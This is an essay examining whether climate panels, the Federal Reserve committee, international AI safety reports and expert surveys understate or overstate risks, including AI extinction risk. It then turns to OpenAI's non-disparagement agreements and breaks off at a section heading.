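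Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists err "on the side of least drama", although climate sceptics often accuse them of exaggerating to win attention and funding. Brysse and colleagues think scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one because scientists value restraint. Political attacks also encourage this caution, but the group doesn't think they are the main cause. It points out that many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry or government had a stake in the answer.

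Brysse and colleagues also describe what can happen to scientists who raise an alarm. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, because they had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". The researchers had warned only that a hole was possible, so its absence didn't prove them wrong, and an Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did open in 2011. Brysse and colleagues knew of no similar attack on scientists for being too calm.

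The most direct evidence of shading comes from their interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many future scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in IPCC reports. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of those reports, thought each one had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He believed the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, had made later authors more cautious. These are two people's impressions, and they don't show how often authors reported lower figures than they believed.

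### West Antarctic ice

The West Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level by 3–6 metres if it broke up, probably over centuries or longer. In its first three reports, the IPCC judged that the ice sheet was unlikely to make a major contribution to sea level rise this century. While authors were preparing the fourth report, published in 2007, satellites showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than computer models had predicted. The authors no longer trusted the models but had nothing to replace them with.

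According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors had at least four options. They could have used the old models with a warning, given a range of rough estimates from simpler methods, or presented their total as a probable minimum. Instead, they added up the contributions they could calculate, such as melting glaciers and the expansion of warming water, and assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its recent rate. This gave a projected rise of 0.18–0.59 metres by 2100.

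The report's chapter on climate projections included an illustrative figure of up to 0.17 metres for faster ice flow, according to Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. Adding it would have raised the top of the range to 0.76 metres, but the report's authors left it out of the total because they couldn't judge its likelihood. The summary's table omitted the figure and noted only, in a column heading, that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The accompanying text warned that larger values were possible, but a planner who copied only the numbers would have missed that warning.

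O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed IPCC authors for *The rapid disintegration of projections*, and none mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. New data had removed the old agreement, and the way the IPCC had divided up chapters and chosen writing teams then made it harder to replace. A separate IPCC working group, which covered the effects of climate change, did present a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution, using much the same science as the group that withheld an estimate.

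O'Reilly and colleagues suggested that the authors could have published the competing numbers and admitted that they disagreed. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC for overconfidence, reached a similar view in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012). She saw no misconduct, but thought that leaving out the ice sheet did little to help policymakers, and she would have preferred the full range of plausible scenarios, including rough calculations. Curry and the researchers who think the IPCC is too cautious presumably disagree about how big the danger is, which makes their agreement on this point more persuasive.

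Warnings can also weaken after the panel has finished. In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave "likely" ranges for sea level, meaning there was about a one-in-three chance that the true level would fall outside them. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these ranges without an IPCC author to explain them. Four treated the ranges as 90% certain, and none used them as the IPCC had intended. If the chance of falling outside a range is split evenly between its two ends, those four assessments implied a 5% chance of exceeding the upper figure, when the IPCC meant about 17%.

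### How the projections held up

If panels habitually understate danger, their old projections should be too low. The record on sea level is mixed:

| IPCC report | Comparison with observations |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Sea level rose less than the central projection |
| 1996 | Almost 8 cm projected over 30 years, about 9 cm observed |
| 2001 | Less than 2 mm a year projected, 3.3 mm a year observed from 1993 to 2006 |
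| 2013 | Regional projections agreed with observations across 96% of the ocean's area |

The comparisons for 1990 and 2001 come from earlier studies that Brysse and colleagues reviewed. The 1996 comparison comes from a 2025 paper by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues, described in Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. Törnqvist was amazed at how well such crude models had done, but the 1996 report's success was partly luck. It underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, yet its total was only about 1 cm too low, so its projections for other sources must have been roughly 1 cm too high.

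More recent projections don't look systematically low. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, by Camargo, is the source of the 2013 comparison. It also found that projections tended to be too high for the part of sea-level change caused by water and ice moving between land and ocean. This is a problem for Brysse and colleagues, because the least-drama argument has had the most support on melting ice.

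Even where projections were too low, the cause could be delay rather than restraint. A panel that waits for solid evidence will lag behind events, and when a problem is getting steadily worse, that lag produces underestimates even if nobody is afraid of sounding alarmist. Brysse and colleagues accept that something like this may account for individual cases. If the ice had unexpectedly stabilised, the same lag would have produced overestimates.

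None of these comparisons tests the estimate that dropped out in 2007. Three decades of ordinary sea-level rise show that the central projections were reasonable, but they are very weak evidence about the chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse later this century. Most disputes about AI catastrophe are likewise about a rare outcome with no track record, and a panel could forecast next year's AI systems perfectly and still greatly underestimate or overestimate the risk of extinction.

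### When leaving it out is right

A panel that excludes a frightening estimate may be doing its job. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2024) describe what can happen when planners don't wait for a panel, in *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science*. A 2016 study in *Nature* by Robert DeConto and David Pollard found that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. Most of this rise came from a proposed process in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them has gone. The study got more media attention than any other climate paper that year.

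Within months, a report for the city of Boston used the study to estimate a "maximum possible" sea-level rise of 3.2 metres. A US government report in 2017 raised its most extreme global scenario from 2.0 to 2.5 metres, and California advised planners to consider 3.1 metres for critical assets in San Francisco. Other scientists then questioned how the study had modelled the ice and whether the cliff process was needed to explain high sea levels in the distant past. In 2021, DeConto, Pollard and others published a lower projection for this century. The US government dropped its 2.5-metre scenario the following year.

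Lipscomb and colleagues conclude that planners should act on a claim only when a diverse group of experts has found several independent lines of good evidence for it. They have seen some people press for lower projections to save money on coastal defences, and others press for very high ones to motivate cuts in emissions. On their account, the 2016 estimate was an example of the upward filter, because it reached decision-makers on its novelty before other scientists had checked it.

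The two episodes can be reconciled because they involved different mistakes. In 2007, the panel had too little evidence to predict faster ice flow, but it also had little reason to expect constant flow, which its total assumed. An even-handed panel would have treated both assumptions as unsupported. The 2007 panel's mistake was to give a headline range that looked complete, and that would have been a mistake even if the ice had later slowed down. Boston's planners made the mistake of treating one unconfirmed study as a settled finding.

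The IPCC's 2021 report avoided both mistakes by keeping two sets of projections. Under very high emissions, sea-level rise had a 5% chance of exceeding 1.6 metres by 2100 when the projections included only processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence, and a 5% chance of exceeding 2.4 metres when they also included poorly understood ones such as collapsing ice cliffs. A later IPCC graph shows a high-end case as a separate dashed curve, so the warning stays with the graph when someone copies it. Lipscomb and colleagues still wouldn't base broad policy on the higher set, except where caution costs little, for example when putting a new building three metres above the sea costs about the same as putting it two metres above.

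Their rule would be hard to apply to AI catastrophe. No estimate of the chance of extinction, whether 0.1% or 20%, rests on several independent lines of good evidence, so a panel that followed the rule would publish none of them. Officials would still have to decide what to do, and many would carry on as though the risk were negligible. Excluding weak estimates therefore favours the low ones unless the panel also makes clear that it has no grounds for saying the risk is low.

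### The Federal Reserve's tapes

Outsiders rarely find out what panel members said before they agreed. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is an exception. Its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that transcripts going back to the 1970s still existed. The committee soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare how members spoke when they thought the discussion was private with how they spoke once they knew it would become public.

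The transcripts show how much disagreement a consensus can hide. In *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005), the economist Ellen Meade found that between 1989 and 1997 members disagreed with the proposed interest rate about 30% of the time in discussion but voted against it only about 7.5% of the time. The votes therefore recorded only about a quarter of the disagreement.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and David Stasavage examined how publication affected the discussion itself. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. This fits reputation models, in which people keep quiet when an unusual opinion could make them look foolish. But other things changed at about the same time. The committee began to announce its decisions immediately in 1994, and members may have had less to argue about as the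 economy settled into a long expansion.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found a way round this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They reasoned that newer members should respond more strongly to publicity because they had more of a reputation to build, whereas changes in the economy would affect newcomers and veterans alike. They used software to sort members' remarks from 1987 to 2006 by topic, and compared how the two groups changed.

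Publicity had a good effect and a bad one. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests that they prepared better. When the committee discussed what to do, the same members spoke up less often and sounded more like Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues call the first effect discipline and the second conformity. To see which mattered more, they measured how much members' choice of topics influenced what their colleagues discussed later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so the researchers concluded that discipline probably outweighed conformity. But members can be influential without being right, so this measure can't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

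In both studies, members moved towards the chairman's position, whatever he had proposed. Neither study found that they held back only bad news. If the same thing happens on a panel about AI, a worried chair could pull estimates up as easily as a calm one could pull them down. The studies also suggest that publishing a panel's discussions under members' names would make members better prepared but less willing to disagree. A member who privately put a risk at ten times the chair's estimate would then have more reason to keep quiet.

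### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK government modelled the report's guiding principles partly on those of the IPCC. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts. An advisory panel includes nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

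Unlike the IPCC's procedure, this one doesn't require governments to approve the text. Their nominees give technical feedback, which the writers are free to accept or reject. AI companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also comment on drafts, but they have no veto either. A government or company that dislikes a high estimate therefore has to persuade the writers to remove it. But the writers can also leave out whatever they want, and a worried chair has more influence than he would over a text that needed every government's consent.

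The range of people involved offers some protection against a one-sided result. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to answer the AI Impacts survey because he found it too slanted towards doom. Arvind Narayanan, another adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, have argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to unfold. But a list of names can't show whose comments the writers accepted.

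The International AI Safety Report mostly deals with disagreement by describing it. The first edition, published in January 2025, said that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be severe. This conveys the spread of opinion more honestly than a compromise figure would, but a minister can't tell from it whether "modest" means 1% or 20%, or how many experts hold each view.

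The second edition added numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD, which range from stagnation to much faster progress. Both concern what AI will be able to do by 2030, not how much harm it will cause. The executive summary gives no probability for any risk it covers. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, a statement that experts could accept whether they put the probability of losing control at 0.1% or 30%.

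So the report leaves out low estimates as well as high ones, and it isn't obvious which way this misleads. Readers who take the lack of a number to mean that the risk is small will worry too little, while those who notice that loss of control has its own section, beside well-documented harms such as fraud, may worry too much. The second edition also covers only risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities and drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. This gives the more dramatic dangers a larger share of the reader's attention.

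The effect of delay probably has a clearer direction. As with the ice sheets, a careful panel that relies on last year's evidence will tend to understate something that keeps growing. The second edition came out in February 2026 and used evidence from before December 2025. By then, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, the half-hour figure would be too low by a factor of three or more by the next annual edition. The team had published two interim updates between the first and second editions because the field was moving so fast.

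Bengio confirmed that the United States let its name appear on the first edition but declined to back the second, although it had commented on drafts. It is unclear whether the US objected to the content or was retreating from international agreements, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The 29 countries that nominated advisers include China, India and the United Kingdom. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government, but the nominees promise to promote its findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. The report therefore lacks a US nominee to promote it in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

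### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from an open call for candidates, with limits on how many could share a nationality or an employer, and they serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. As with the International AI Safety Report, countries that supported the panel did not commit to endorsing its findings.

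Governments could have had more control over the UN AI panel's reports. To win political support, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting a council amend the panel's report by a two-thirds majority, with notes recording dissenting opinions. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, a single determined government can hold up a sentence. A two-thirds rule would prevent that, but it would let a large enough bloc rewrite a finding that all the scientists support. In the design the UN chose, governments appoint the members and receive the reports but don't edit them.

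The panel's job is to summarise research in annual reports and shorter briefs, without recommending policies. It released a preliminary report shortly before a meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The UN invited all 193 member states to the meeting, including those that had voted against the panel or abstained, and according to Brookings, the report informed the discussions there. Few other channels could give so many governments the same assessment of AI at once.

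Critics writing for Tech Policy Press argued that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. They noted that part of the money came from a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector, and called for the panel to publish each member's interests individually. The European Medicines Agency does this in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review members' disclosures in confidence. Publication would let readers check whether members who played a risk up or down had something to gain, though it wouldn't stop members from slanting their estimates.

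## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI risk

The International AI Safety Report describes disagreement without putting a number on any risk. Survey researchers ask each expert for a number and don't publish who gave it. This reduces the social risk of giving bad news, so comparing experts' confidential estimates of AI risk with the ones that circulate publicly can help show whether public forecasts are filtered. The confidential estimates should be higher if experts normally hold back bad news, and lower if the most alarming voices get the attention.

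Field cites public estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Confidential estimates are mostly low. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Hinton's public estimate of 10–20% and Amodei's of 25% are well above the median but much closer to the mean, which is pulled up by a minority of researchers with high estimates.

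Someone who hears only from famous people who warn about AI will therefore get a higher estimate of the risk than someone who reads the survey's median. Hinton and Amodei may be more worried than most of their colleagues, so the difference doesn't show that anyone exaggerated.

Even a confidential survey carries some risk for respondents. AI Impacts (2022) promised respondents to an earlier survey that it would publish their answers anonymously, but it also collected their location and IP address and warned that the authorities could lawfully order it to share data. An employee of an AI company might still have chosen their words carefully.

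### One word for several catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to the same pool of forecasters in each wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025) were 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, so the panel is much broader than a survey of AI researchers.

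In the ninth wave of its survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress adds danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one happened.

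LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. This is much broader than extinction, but it leaves out cases where AI permanently takes power away from people without killing them, which the AI Impacts question treats as equivalent to extinction.

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a far looser threshold, defining a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual.

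| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years | 2030 | Median 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2100 | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

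A newspaper could truthfully report that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 below 0.1%, or above 20%. Most of that difference probably comes from how "catastrophe" is defined, and very little from how free the experts felt to speak. A gap between a public estimate and a confidential one is evidence of a filter only if both refer to the same event.

### Small changes in wording

Even with a fixed definition, the wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by giving randomly chosen groups in the AI Impacts survey different versions of the same questions. The aggregate forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116, although an occupation is more or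 less a bundle of tasks.

Answers about extinction varied less with the wording of the question, but were not entirely consistent. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10% for human inability to control AI causing them. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should be lower. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

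Question format had a much larger effect in a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. When respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. When they gave it as odds of one in some number, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the first answer is 750,000 times the second. Both formats influence the answers, because people rarely type a percentage with five zeros after the decimal point, and a list of very rare events encourages them to give similarly low odds.

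The same habit may explain why the AI Impacts figure has barely changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Yet the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. Perhaps researchers think the danger doesn't depend on how soon such machines arrive. But many may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", which also makes an expert sound sober. If so, a confidential survey doesn't remove the wish to sound reasonable, because people also want to seem reasonable to themselves.

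### Who answers

In *FAQ*, Grace defends the AI Impacts survey against the charge that worried researchers dominated it. Only 15% of the people she and her colleagues contacted took part, but the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen up to three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Few people can therefore have left in protest at the questions about extinction.

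Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no strong reason to join a survey to warn about AI, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the result. It is weaker evidence about sceptics who didn't take part, such as Thomas Dietterich, who objected to the questions.

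Grace thinks there were few of them. A tiny informal poll suggested that at most about 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. Suppose that figure is right, that all of these people would have answered close to zero, and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part. Out of every 100 people invited, 8.5 would then be missing sceptics. To find the true median, one would have to look slightly below the middle of the published answers, at the percentile

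$$\frac{50-8.5}{100-8.5}\approx 45\%$$

Grace reports that the answer there was still 5% for at least one of the two sets of extinction questions. The mean would fall from 16.2% to about 14.8%. Overturning the result would require many more sceptics than this, though nobody has measured how many there are.

Some known differences in participation bias the results in the other direction. People with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did put the chance of extinction or disempowerment higher. Women were also less likely to respond, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

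Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's older poll, from 2012 and 2013, shows how much the choice of group can matter. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives results for four groups:

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on human-level AI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
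| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

These were estimates of the long-run effect of human-level AI, assuming someone built it. The two groups with the highest response rates were also the most worried. They had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking. Weighting each group by the number of people invited rather than the number who replied would lower the overall mean from 18% to about 12%.

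The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, declined to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, calling the exercise a waste of time. The organisers had asked people to reply even if they thought it futile. They later persuaded three non-respondents to answer, but compared only the predicted dates for human-level AI. Two of the three were from the group of most-cited authors, and on average those two expected it sooner than their group did. So even this rare follow-up with non-respondents didn't show whether they were less worried about the risk.

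Self-selection is probably stronger when people can volunteer. The Delphi researchers emailed 826 experts, directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 participants, two in five of the total, came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. The study's warning about volunteers may apply to many of them. Participants also rated only the risks they knew well, and people tend to specialise in dangers they take seriously.

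Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of respondents to a voluntary survey on AI progress in 2025 gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes like extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. But the voluntary group's median forecasts of how AI systems would score on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Worried respondents aren't necessarily badly informed, so an official who discarded their answers could lose good forecasters as well as alarmists.

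Most of Field's 111 respondents were academics who had published at a large machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme in which Field was taking part. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated, but a campaigner on either side could quote one figure and leave out the other.

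### Do experts misjudge each other?

Pluralistic ignorance would make experts hide their worries because they wrongly think their colleagues don't share them. Researchers can test for this by asking each expert for their own risk estimate and their guess at the group's median. If worried experts are keeping quiet, the guesses should be below the actual median.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on a subject related to AI risk. It asked them for the probability that someone will have created a digital mind (a computer system capable of subjective experience) by 2040. Each expert also guessed the median answer of the other experts in their field, and part of their pay depended on how accurate that guess was.

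| Field | People | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other sciences | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

AI research and policy experts underestimated their peers by 18 percentage points, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may stop people from saying that digital minds could come soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. The forecasters overestimated their peers, but there were only seven of them.

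The rival explanation is that the experts judged opinion in their field correctly but didn't allow for the fact that people who expect digital minds soon are more likely to join a study of them. Caviola and Saad mention a larger and more representative survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. Researchers in general would then give less than 50% for 2040, which is closer to the guess of 32%. That survey also asked about a broader category, since Caviola and Saad counted only digital minds with at least roughly a human capacity for wellbeing. Self-selection therefore seems the better explanation, although it may not account for the whole gap.

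Neither explanation applies directly to AI risk. Saying that computers may soon have feelings could make an expert look eccentric in a way that worrying about cyberattacks doesn't. A better test would be to ask a random sample of AI researchers to estimate the probability of a defined catastrophe and to guess the sample's median estimate.

### A gap that survived private discussion

If experts disagree in public mainly because some are slanting their estimates, they should agree more when they can talk privately and at length. The Forecasting Research Institute has arranged such discussions twice.

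In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Eighty were experts on various global dangers, and 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported that the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

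The two groups differed in more than their forecasting records. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the world's most important problems, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the experts may have been unusually worried before the tournament started. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and their skill may not extend to forecasts about 2100.

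The institute then brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for a longer discussion of this subject alone, which Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read material chosen by both sides, questioned each other and revised their forecasts. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The researchers also looked for possible events before 2030 that would bring the groups' forecasts closer, but even the best candidates would have closed only a small part of the remaining gap of about 20 percentage points.

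The sceptics accepted that AI could go badly wrong. Their median forecast for bad outcomes within a thousand years, including a collapse in human wellbeing, was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly AI would become powerful and how well people would respond.

Messenger cost alone can't easily explain this result. Any sceptics who privately put the risk at 10% had weeks to say so to people who would have welcomed it. Any concerned participants who had been exaggerating could have lowered their forecasts further than they did. Some social pressure may have remained, because each participant had joined as a member of one side and changing sides can be embarrassing. But a difference between 0.12% and 20% that lasts through eight weeks of argument looks mostly like real disagreement. The organisers picked people because they disagreed,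 so the size of the gap is not evidence of how much AI experts in general disagree.

Disagreement among experts also makes it matter whose forecasts reach decision-makers. When some experts put the risk at 0.12% and others at 20%, a minister who hears from only one side can be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, even if everyone is sincere.

### Which way the evidence leans

Surveys on AI risk probably include too many worried people, especially when anyone can volunteer. The bias in the AI Impacts survey seems modest, because researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as respondents overall. The bias in the Delphi study could be much larger.

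Public discussion may have the opposite bias. Grace notes that people have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, yet more than a third of respondents gave an outcome that bad at least a 10% chance. The public also seems less alarmed than experts about some harms. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. If news reports had greatly exaggerated the danger of such events, the public's figure would probably be the highest.

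Only about 10% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said that the effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Many of the others may have had no estimate of the risk until they were asked for one. Their absence from public debate therefore doesn't mean that thousands of AI researchers are hiding their fears, and it can be explained without the social cost of bad news. It still leaves decision-makers with an incomplete picture.

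*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that most LEAP forecasts of AI progress fell far short of what leaders of AI companies had said about imminent superintelligence. An official who listened mainly to those leaders would expect faster progress than the median expert did, however dangerous the official thought AI was.

Public writing about AI doesn't seem especially calm either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI systems answered the AI Impacts question. Their 10% figure is twice the researchers' median, and it may partly reflect public discussion, since these systems learn largely from published text. But companies also train them in how to handle sensitive subjects, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

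That paper came out in November 2026 but still compared the systems with researchers surveyed in 2023. Grace and her colleagues ran another survey in 2024, and in 2025 she described its results as coming soon. Expert opinion can change a lot in three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that, within nine months, LEAP's forecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. The next wave covered catastrophe, and the one after that, reported in the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits such as longer lives. An official who compares a 2023 survey with a 2026 interview could easily mistake a change of mind for a difference between private and public views.

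None of these surveys randomly assigned experts to answer either under their own names or anonymously. Doing so would let researchers compare forecasts of the same event, made on the same date by similar groups of people. Higher anonymous estimates would be direct evidence that experts lower their figures when others can see them, and lower anonymous estimates would suggest that they exaggerate for an audience. Researchers would also need to count the refusals in each group, since an expert who fears the consequences of a high estimate may prefer to give none.

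## Case reports from inside AI companies

Most surveys don't publish who gave which answer, so they can't show what happens to someone who gives an unwelcome warning openly. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 give some idea. Employees at both companies have publicly criticised their employer, sometimes with a lot of their own money at stake, and executives have had to reply.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

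Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms that month. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Those who signed couldn't tell anyone the agreement existed. OpenAI wasn't listed on a stock exchange, so staff could usually cash out their equity only in sales the company organised, and its documents allowed it to exclude people from those sales.

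Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, by refusing. He later told the *New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the promise; Kokotajlo kept his stake.

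Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat may still have had an effect, because the company had no reason to carry it out against people who kept quiet. The terms let former employees praise OpenAI's safety work but not criticise it, so outsiders would have heard too much praise even if everyone who spoke was honest. The secrecy clause made this bias harder to correct. In the economists' models of disclosure, readers can infer something from silence if they know why people might be silent, but before May 2024 outsiders had little reason to suspect that former employees could lose millions of dollars by speaking out.

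The agreements restricted criticism of OpenAI, not risk estimates as such. A former employee could perhaps have estimated a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe without breaking the agreement, but few people would want to risk most of their savings to find out.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and it backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

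Some employees still didn't feel safe speaking out after the terms were withdrawn. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to give up such terms and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

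### Research that OpenAI was slow to publish

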